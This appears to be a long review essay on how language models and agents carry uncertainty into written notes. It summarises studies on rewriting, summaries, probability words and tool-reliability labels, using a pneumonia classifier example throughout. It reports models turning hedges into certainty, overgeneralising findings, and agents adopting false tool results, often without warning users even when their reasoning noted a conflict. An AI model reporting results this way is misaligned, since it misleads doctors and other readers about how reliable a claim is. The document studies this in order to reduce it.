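Random word choice doesn't explain the distortion either. In the main experiments, the models sampled each word from among the likely options. When the researchers switched to greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly because the models added certainty.

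Very tentative sentences can hardly become more tentative, but this does not seem to be the only reason models make them more certain. The researchers tested this by comparing equal numbers of the least and most certain scientific findings. If limited room were the only cause, models should have raised certainty in the least certain sentences about as often as they lowered it in the most certain ones. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised it in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

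Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already believe. They asked the models how far they supported each scientific finding, and the answers had almost no correlation with the changes in certainty (about −0.1).

Two explanations remain possible. The models may have learned the conventions of each kind of writing, such as the confident tone of science news and the careful grading of doubt in radiology. This fits the lower rates for radiology, but it doesn't easily explain why plain paraphrasing of scientific findings adds certainty. The added certainty could instead come from the later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly. Earlier research on question answering found that models came to prefer confident wording after this stage, but Belem and colleagues did not compare rewrites from before and after it.

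### Repeated rewriting

A patient's record may pass through several models, so small changes could add up. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, but the share of radiology sentences with raised certainty kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that share was 20% after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed roughly flat.

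If each paraphrase had independently raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences that were still faithful, 67% of the sentences would have been overstated after five paraphrases. The actual share was lower, probably because many radiology sentences, such as "the right lung is clear", contain no hedge to remove.

In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". Radiology text contains about three times as many uncertainty words as the scientific findings, which gives a model more opportunities for this kind of drift. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this is the cause. A developer can keep the drift from compounding by having each model work from the original note rather than the latest version.

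Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran much longer chains and measured factual accuracy instead of certainty. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translated English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. Accuracy fell slowly when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai. Models also lost facts when they repeatedly rephrased text in English.

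In one of their rewriting chains, the original news story was about a lorry that shed its load and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was worth "up to £50,000". By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. A check that only looked for "50,000" in the final text would have missed the changes in currency and meaning.

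### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep every hedge and still overstate its source by making the claim broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
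- a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied;
- a recommendation to act.

In one case, a 26-week drug trial found that two specific doses of dulaglutide worked better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. An agent could similarly turn a tool's record that "the classifier was right on 80% of the test scans" into "the classifier is reliable".

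Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts, though summaries of abstracts by four of the ten models, the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, weren't significantly broader than the originals. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with press officers.

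Sometimes the text an agent retrieves already overstates the result. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, and abstracts generally stated it more strongly. An agent whose search tool returns only abstracts may therefore overstate findings even if it summarises the abstracts perfectly.

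### Asking the model to be careful

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Belem and colleagues added three to their prompts for the scientific findings, one at a time. The first two, to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate, reduced distortion somewhat, but the model still leaned towards certainty. The third told it to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

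With the third instruction, errors in the two directions nearly balanced: about 19% of paraphrases raised certainty and 21% lowered it. This improves the average over many notes, but a single note read by a doctor still has about a 40% chance of sounding more or less sure than its source.

When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models a vaguer instruction, not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with a simple request for a summary (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table gives the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had one themselves.

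| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They haven't tested this, and I wouldn't give it much weight. Belem and colleagues' instruction not to hallucinate had no such effect, though they used newer models and a different measure. Together, the two results suggest naming the exact property to keep, such as the degree of certainty, instead of asking for accuracy in general.

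Advice on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, conflicts more directly. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Mohamed and colleagues also found that low temperatures preserved facts better. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty when they used greedy decoding, which is the same as temperature 0. The studies differ in their models, tasks and measures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Setting the temperature to 0 to protect the facts in a note may not protect its hedges.

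### Probabilities in written explanations

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) started from classifier output, which is much closer to the pneumonia case than the prose used in the experiments described so far. They trained classifiers to predict outcomes such as bad credit risk or failing a school year. Five language models then explained the resulting decisions to the people affected, in at most 250 words. Each prompt included the person's details, the predicted probability, the threshold for an unfavourable decision and the three features that most influenced the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told one loan applicant that "our assessment determined a 70% likelihood of credit risk".

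For 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the models stated the predicted probability correctly in every explanation. The exception was the small model Ministral 14B, which stated it correctly in 90.5% of its explanations for a dataset on employees. A separate model extracted the figures from the explanations. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found that 94 were entirely correct.

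The models were less reliable about the reasons for the number. The two smallest models gave the wrong direction for about a quarter of the most important features, usually by presenting something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. GPT-4o mini did this in 37 of 39 cases where an employee's one to five years of experience had counted in their favour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.6% of the time. So an explanation can state "70%" correctly and still give the wrong reasons for it.

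It also doesn't show that 70% is the real frequency. The researchers trained their classifiers with balanced class weights, which make rare outcomes count for more and tend to inflate their predicted probabilities. A report can quote such a score accurately and still misstate the frequency, as it would by quoting tool B's 0.72 for a group in which 40% have pneumonia. The wording "our assessment determined" at least attributes the number to a source.

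### Do numbers survive better than hedges?

I think the agent should probably always write "72%", but comparing the near-perfect copying of probabilities with distortion rates of 30% to 49% doesn't establish this. The explanation prompts supplied one probability, which was central to the decision the model had to explain, while the rewriting prompts supplied a sentence and mostly left the model free to choose what to keep.

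Models drop numbers when they are free to choose. Belem and colleagues give the example of a trial in which 4.7% of patients in one group and 1.7% in the other stopped treatment because of bleeding. In the rewrite, this becomes "significantly more patients" in the first group. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote a comparison between average scores of 37.4 and 17.7, with standard deviations of 34.7 and 21.0, replacing all four numbers with "substantially superior" but keeping the p-value. The reader learns that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how widely the scores varied within each group. Peters and Chin-Yee also quote a summary that drops every effect size from an experiment on climate disinformation and states that exposure "significantly undermines" people's beliefs.

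These are individual examples, and neither study reports how often numbers disappear. The paired judge would not measure this well because it compares certainty, not whether numbers are kept. It rated the rewrite of the bleeding result as slightly *less* certain than the original, which is reasonable but does not capture the loss of both percentages.

Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that models are less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). If the same is true of agents, a frightened patient would be less likely to get an explanation of the 72%.

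When agents compress notes to store for later use, the layout of a note could also affect whether its stated doubt survives. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the same doubt either in brackets after the claim or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model then compressed each claim along with several other notes, under a tight word limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Padding the bracketed version with extra words did not help.

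Part of the gain for Haiku came from keeping claims that would otherwise have been dropped. It is more worrying when a claim is kept but stated as plain fact, which happened to 28% of the bracketed claims and 11% of the labelled ones when Haiku had 25 words for eight notes. The problem also depends on the claim's source. In Kwon's earlier paper, *FACTWASH* (2026), 55% of stored notes based on conversational hearsay lost the doubt or attribution attached to the claim, compared with 7% of those based on business email.

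This suggests putting the pneumonia note's probability, interval and classifier name in separate labelled fields. The evidence is indirect, because Kwon's fields held words rather than numbers and the claims were synthetic. Labels also don't fully solve the problem, since Haiku still lost the doubt in about 70% of the labelled notes.

No published experiment seems to have given a model a probability with an interval or error bar and measured what the model kept in its prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues supplied a single probability with no range around it. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) proposes a set of uncertainty scores for forecasts and lists, as future work, having language models turn those scores into written outlooks.

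A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a model the same finding as "72% (95% interval 60% to 82%)", as "72%" and as "probably", then ask for a one-line note, a summary and a chain of five paraphrases. They would then count separately how often the model keeps the estimate, keeps both ends of the interval, and still describes the interval as a range for the probability. The £50,000 car example is a reason to include the last count, because a model could copy 60% and 82% correctly but present them as a range for something else.

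## Studies of how people and models read probability words

Suppose the agent leaves out the figures and writes "Pneumonia is likely." "Likely" is a good word for 0.72. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier research, and in the oldest study, from 1967, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average. But the doctor sees only the word. Different doctors will turn it back into different probabilities, and none of them can recover the interval.

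### What a reader can recover from one word

The table shows the probabilities that 123 people assigned to some common phrases in a 2015 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) used these figures to test early language models.

| Phrase | Median reading | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
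| almost certain | 95% | ±10.9 |
| highly likely | 90% | ±8.4 |
| likely | 70% | ±11.3 |
| probable | 70% | ±14.7 |
| better than even | 60% | ±9.1 |
| about even | 50% | ±4.9 |
| unlikely | 20% | ±15.0 |
| improbable | 10% | ±17.5 |

The spreads are probably standard deviations, in which case about two thirds of readers take "likely" to mean between 59% and 81%. A 1982 study in Duan and colleagues' collection found even less agreement, with a quarter of the readings below 55% and a quarter above 85%.

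The word "likely" adds a lot of noise to the classifier's score. The score's 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.82 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, while the word adds about 11. A doctor who treats at any probability above 0.7 might or might not treat after reading "likely", because the median reading of the word is exactly 0.7.

Other words convey a probability of 0.72 less accurately. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* puts the average reading of "very likely" at 84%, so "Very likely pneumonia" overstates the probability by about 12 points. "Possible pneumonia" is nearly useless because, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people use and interpret "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%.

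How people read a probability word also depends on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was common or, at equal base rates, when its consequences were severe. Readers could therefore interpret "likely" differently before "a cold" than before "lung cancer", even if a classifier returned 0.72 for both.

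*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises reviews which found that each person interprets probability words fairly consistently over time, but that interpretations differ a good deal between people. An agent writing for one doctor could perhaps learn what that doctor means by "likely", but many people read a patient's record. Developers who train models to hedge usually need one value per word, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its word bins from a meta-analysis of human ratings.

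### The climate panel's scale and Budescu's experiments

An organisation can instead fix what each word means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, did this for its reports in a 2010 guidance note that defines seven terms. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

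These ranges overlap. An author could correctly write "likely" for both 0.72 and 0.97, so a reader who knows the scale learns only that the probability is about two in three or more. Other bodies define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. Even trained authors find a fixed scale hard to use, and Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that the IPCC's authors applied theirs inconsistently.

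David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public reads probability words as the IPCC intends, using 25 samples from 24 countries. Participants read, for example, that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. Only a small minority gave a probability above 90%, and the vast majority put it at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu worked. In general, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The 70% figure is also well below the 84% average in the health review, which again suggests that the setting strongly affects how people read these words.

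Budescu and colleagues then printed the numerical range beside each word. For the most extreme words, this doubled the share of readings that agreed with the IPCC's scale. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, even with the figures in front of them. Budescu's explanation was that some people couldn't fully set aside their own views about the climate.

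In later advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended that authors narrow the printed range whenever the data allow, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)". If an agent writes "Likely (66%–100%)", a reader could easily mistake the range that defines "likely" for the classifier's interval. The agent could instead write "Likely (60%–82%)", which gives the interval the tool returned but still omits the 72%.

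### What models answer when asked for a number

Early language models were bad at interpreting probability words. When Sileo and Moens had GPT-2 choose between a suitable word and one at least 40 percentage points off, it did no better than guessing. Current models' interpretations are much closer to people's.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed almost exactly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people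 at about 37%.

The models' numbers for the other words were also somewhat higher than people's. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, an average difference of about 5 points per word. The difference is about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and between 1 and 2 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". If models write by the same scale, people will tend to read a model's "likely" as slightly less probable than the probability it stands for. Petridis and colleagues suspected that the gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence was weak, and the difference wasn't significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

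Another of their tests resembles the agent's task of putting 0.72 into words. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

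Those errors arise when a model reads its own words. If one model writes the note and another reads it, any difference in the numbers they attach to the same words probably adds to the error. Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them steadier, but it doesn't reliably help. GPT-OSS-20B once put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

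### Why another 2026 study found much larger gaps

Duan and colleagues concluded that models differ substantially from people in how they express uncertainty in words. They had GPT-4o and other models answer exam questions using uncertainty phrases, then used an algorithm to give each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, the value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 in human ratings.

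The two 2026 results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Petridis and colleagues asked models what the words mean, while Duan and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o's use of the words tracked its success. A model can say that "very likely" means 85% and still use it for answers that are often wrong. This is a calibration problem, like tool B's, and knowing the vocabulary better wouldn't solve it.

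Some of the fitted values also look unreliable. "Likely" received exactly 0, as if GPT-4o used it to mean "impossible". Many phrases are rare, so the algorithm pulls the values of similar phrases towards each other to steady the estimates. It appears to measure similarity by shared runs of three letters, which makes "likely" closer to "unlikely" than to "very likely", so the pull, though weak, is in the wrong direction. The fitted values still predicted errors better than the human ones did. On school maths problems, they raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.60.

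A third method uses a model's choices to infer how it reads a probability word. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave models a choice between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and a chance described only by a word. They took the word's value to be the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time.

| Phrase | Human ratings (Duan and colleagues) | GPT-4o, fitted to correct answers | GPT-5 mini, from choices | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from choices |
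|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% | 68% | 98% | 97% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% | 68% | 52% |
| likely | 66% | 0% | 50% | 46% |

The model choices imply lower probabilities for "likely" and "very likely" than people assign to these words. Part of the gap could come from a preference for definite odds, since a model might choose a stated 60% over a vague "likely" even if it would translate the word as 70%.

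Wang and colleagues also replaced the percentages in a set of lotteries with words, roughly matched to how each model had interpreted them. This changed the models' choices and the estimates of how strongly they weighed losses against gains. A model given "likely" instead of 0.72 may therefore decide differently even if it can convert the word to a number accurately, although the matching was too rough to be sure.

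### When the model already has a belief

A model's reading of another speaker's probability word also depends on whether the model agrees with the speaker. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) first tested 94 people and 10 models on statements that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Seven of the models matched the typical human answers better than an individual person did on average.

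The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half true and half false. The right answer depends only on the probability word the speaker used, so it shouldn't matter whether the statement is true. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average for false statements, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. With 400 more statements, all but one of the models still showed a significant gap, of 6 to 17 points.

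The same thing seemed to happen in writing. When ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that each called a finding "probable", it used "Conclude" for the passage on climate change and "Possible Link" for the one on vaccines and autism.

An agent could count its evidence twice if its own view of a claim affects how it reads a probability word. Suppose a radiologist writes "probable pneumonia" but the patient has no fever or cough. The agent may read "probable" as a lower number because the missing symptoms make it doubt the diagnosis, and then lower its estimate again for the same reason. A stated probability of 72% makes this less likely, though Belem and colleagues didn't test percentages.

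Later studies don't clearly show this bias. Petridis and colleagues gave models the words without any statement attached, so the gaps of a few points they found can't come from beliefs about a particular claim. In the rewriting experiments of *From 'May' to 'Is'*, how much a model supported a finding had almost no correlation with how much it distorted the finding's certainty. Newer models may have less of this bias, or the bias may affect the numbers they give more than their paraphrases.

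### What users infer about a model's confidence

The doctor also has to judge how far to trust the agent, and longer answers make this harder. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read three older models' answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

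People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from their explanations.

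In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the shortest contained only the answer and the hedge. People responded strongly to the hedge, as they should. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text didn't help them spot errors (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). A page of reasoning about the scan could therefore make "pneumonia is likely" sound more certain.

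Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions, which they gave after seeing the model's, did not become more accurate. This was a simulation from existing ratings. Most participants were also not experts in the subjects, so doctors reading about a patient might behave differently. The result still suggests that even three levels of wording carry useful information if they track the model's internal confidence.

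### Words, numbers or both

Words can be a reasonable choice when the estimate has to come from the language model itself. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *IDEA* that models were more consistent when they chose from a scale of phrases than when they gave exact percentages. Their system asks the model for phrases and learns from its answers what number each phrase stands for. Using a fixed human scale instead lowered the system's average F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 6.8 points. But the X-ray classifier has already returned 0.72, so the agent gains nothing by turning it into a phrase.

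Replacing "72%" with a vaguer word doesn't remove the error if the tool is badly calibrated. Only 40 in 100 patients for whom tool B returns 0.72 have pneumonia, so "likely" is wrong too. A more common argument against the number is that it looks too precise for a tool that may be badly calibrated. This worry is fair, and the agent should address it by correcting the number if it has the tool's record. Otherwise, the agent should say which tool produced the number and that nobody has checked the tool's calibration.

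Giving both a number and a probability word seems best for most readers, with the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely [20% chance]" tended to give answers towards the extreme end of the range or beyond it, much as they did for "unlikely" alone. Answers for "20% chance [unlikely]" fell about evenly on either side of the correct one. The experiment covered only a low probability, but using the same order does no harm at 0.72: "The classifier gives a 72% probability of pneumonia (likely; 95% interval 60% to 82%)."

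Having ordinary software pick the word from a published table would also be safer than letting the model choose. The same score would then always produce the same word, whichever model wrote the note.

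## Experiments on how agents weigh a tool's stated reliability

Language models are uneven in how they choose phrases to describe a tool's output, and a fixed table would remove that choice. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests how models choose by varying the output of a simulated prediction tool and recording which phrase a model picks to describe it. No other published experiment seems to come closer to changing only a tool's score and measuring the wording.

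The researchers created 100 imaginary predictions, one for each combination of ten probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and ten levels of precision. For each prediction they drew 100 sample probabilities, like those an uncertainty-aware classifier might return, and put them in a prompt about flooding, cancer or one of four other subjects. Nine models then chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was.

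The models generally chose the same phrase when the researchers repeated a prompt, but they were worse at using stronger phrases for higher probabilities. The paper's calibration score penalises reversals in this order and unused phrases, but it doesn't test whether "likely" is the right word for 0.72. Scores were much lower for certainty than for likelihood.

The scoring may explain part of that gap. It ranks predictions by their precision setting, but the spread of the samples also depends on the probability. Samples for a probability of 0.95 at the lowest precision have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, compared with about 4 points for samples for 0.55 at the next level up. A model that correctly calls the first set more certain loses marks. But the models still did poorly when given the probability and the precision setting directly, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in turning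 numbers into words.

The models only picked from a list, and none of them called a tool or wrote a note. Most were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them. Experiments with real tool calls mostly test the more basic question of whether the agent relies on the result at all.

### How often agents pass on false results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) changed what three tools returned to agents running on 14 models. The sub-agent in the table is a second language model that summarises documents for the agent.

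| Tool | Example of a plausible false result | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A former chancellor, Olaf Scholz, is Germany's current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | The Transformer, a neural network design, uses convolution instead of attention | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | The answer to a calculation is off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The adoption rate is how often false content from a tool ends up in the agent's final answer. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, because agents use tools for things they don't know. The override rate is therefore the same measure restricted to questions that the model answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading false search results.

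Four larger models did somewhat better on a subset of 90 search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

The agents rejected many of the stranger results. They adopted 12.6% of search results with substitutions like "11" for the name of the German chancellor, and 36.9% of those with invented names or wildly implausible numbers. In arithmetic, the agents adopted 56.3% of the plausible false results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it.

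Whether a number came from a tool or the user also mattered for arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of false results when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user's message stated the same numbers. The tool prompt told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, which may explain part of the gap. But Kawada and Kellis (2026) also found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that models gave up more of their prior belief when a value came from a tool than when a user stated it.

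### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models wrote before giving a false answer. Two Qwen models with full reasoning traces mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code-executor runs where they adopted the false result, and mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. Yet the smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the larger one in 12 of 173.

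Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, produced most of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. In the pneumonia case, an agent that behaved this way might reason that the classifier's score looks wrong for a patient with no symptoms, but still write "The scan shows pneumonia."

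The 4.2% doesn't measure how often the agents hedged, because the judge counted only warnings that the tool's result was wrong, unverified or in conflict with something else. It ignored general softeners such as "roughly" and "I believe". The search and code prompts also required a short final answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged caveats.

Other tests also show that models can judge a result correctly and then ignore that judgment. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer in one trial and to solve the same problem, with that answer supplied, in another. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked only to judge them. An agent's stated trust in a tool result may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will write.

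### Reliability labels of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95

In their most relevant test for an agent that receives a tool score, Yang and colleagues attached a reliability label to every false search result. The label was either a number or the word "Low" or "High". Six models answered the same 418 questions with each label, under the instruction "When choosing your answer, consider the stated reliability of each search result." The researchers repeated the test without that instruction. The table shows the average adoption rates.

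| Label | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| High | 74.9% | 74.6% |

Comparing the result for the 0.10 label with the unlabelled 75.4% is misleading, because the unlabelled runs also lacked the instruction to consider reliability. For GPT-OSS-20B, that instruction mattered more than the label's content. Its adoption rate fell from 81.4% to between 67% and 75% when it had the instruction and a label, whether the label was "0.10", "High" or "Wikipedia". With the reliability labels alone, the rate stayed between 78% and 81%.

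Comparing labels that came with the same instruction is safer. On questions where both conditions delivered the false answer, adoption was 2.3 points higher with 0.95 than with 0.10 (95% interval 0.9 to 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for 154 comparisons. Adoption was 4.4 points higher with "High" than with "Low", and that difference remained significant. Without the instruction, no label had a significant average effect.

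An agent that took the numbers literally would have responded far more strongly. Kawada and Kellis use Bayes' rule to derive a formula for a source that is right with probability *r*. The source's report multiplies the odds of the returned answer over a rival by *r*/(1 − *r*), divided by the chance that an error would have produced that particular answer. If the label changes only *r*, raising *r* from 0.10 to 0.95 increases *r*/(1 − *r*) from 1/9 to 19, so the odds should be 171 times as high.

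The small effect could have causes other than an inability to read a reliability figure. All the results in a search carried the same label, so the agent had no better-rated result to choose. If it didn't know the answer, a name from a source rated 0.10 might still have been its best guess. It should then have written something like "possibly Olaf Scholz, according to an unreliable source", but under the adoption rate, that hedged answer is the same failure as a plain "Olaf Scholz". Each search result also already had a relevance score, and the short instruction didn't explain what a reliability of 0.10 meant.

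The experiment also can't show whether labels help agents accept correct results and reject false ones, because every labelled result was false. Adopting a result labelled 0.95 could only lead the agent to a wrong answer, so the ideal adoption rate was zero for every label. Normally, a well-calibrated agent should rely more on a source that is right 95% of the time than on a less reliable one.

Numerical scores can help when they vary from step to step and are informative. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses a second, smaller model to score how likely the agent's proposed tool call is to be correct, based on the probabilities the smaller model assigns to the text of the call. The agent receives this score with the tool result and can adjust its next step. Task success rose by 11.9 points on one benchmark and 13.7 on another.

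Another version of the experiment replaced the real score with a random number. On the benchmark where wrong steps produced no visible error, the real score beat the random one by 7.8 points. The other 4 to 6 points of the gain there seem to come from showing the agent any number at all, perhaps because it prompted the agent to check its work. The 7.8-point difference is good evidence that agents can act on a numerical score. But the score rated the agent's own tool call, and the experiment measured whether tasks succeeded, not how the agent described its confidence.

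### Instructions and training

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions for handling tool results, one at a time. They told the agent to check the result against what it already knew ("Compare"), to make a different follow-up check if the result conflicted with its knowledge ("Verify"), or to state competing claims in the answer and explain which one it used ("Disclose").

| Instruction | False search results adopted | False summaries adopted | False code results adopted | Accuracy with correct search results |
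|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Yang and colleagues recommend Verify as the best balance because Compare reduced accuracy when the search results were correct. Nearly all of that loss came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Qwen3-30B also received far fewer false results under Compare, so it may have stopped searching and relied on its memory.

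The experiment probably underestimates Verify. The researchers planted the same false answer in every search for a given question, so a follow-up search had little chance of finding the correct one. A real agent that doubts a classifier's score could check the patient's history or run a different tool, and might find independent evidence.

Disclose is the closest to what the agent should do in its note, but the adoption rate is a poor measure of it. If an agent presents both claims and then chooses the false one, the answer still counts as an adoption, even though the reader can see the disagreement.

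Training three models on search questions with several standard methods had less consistent effects. The most successful method used 327 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair dealt with the same false result, and rewarded the model for preferring the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption of false results in all three models, but by only 1 to 5 points. Rewarding correct answers slightly raised adoption in two of them. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful runs raised its adoption rate by 12 points and lowered its accuracy when results were correct by 11.

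The models seem to contain information they don't use. A simple classifier that read their internal activity after the first tool return could distinguish accepted false code results from accepted correct ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yang and colleagues then shifted that activity towards its typical state after a false result. In Qwen3-30B, a mild shift reduced adoption of false results from 58% to 45%. The strongest shift reduced it to 3%, but also reduced accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%.

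### Advice with a stated accuracy

Models respond much more to a reliability figure when the prompt explains it and the choice is simple. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed the models an answer from a second language model, along with its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The prompt explained that 70% accuracy meant "a 70% chance of being correct". The second model was fictitious, so the researchers could vary its advice and accuracy freely.

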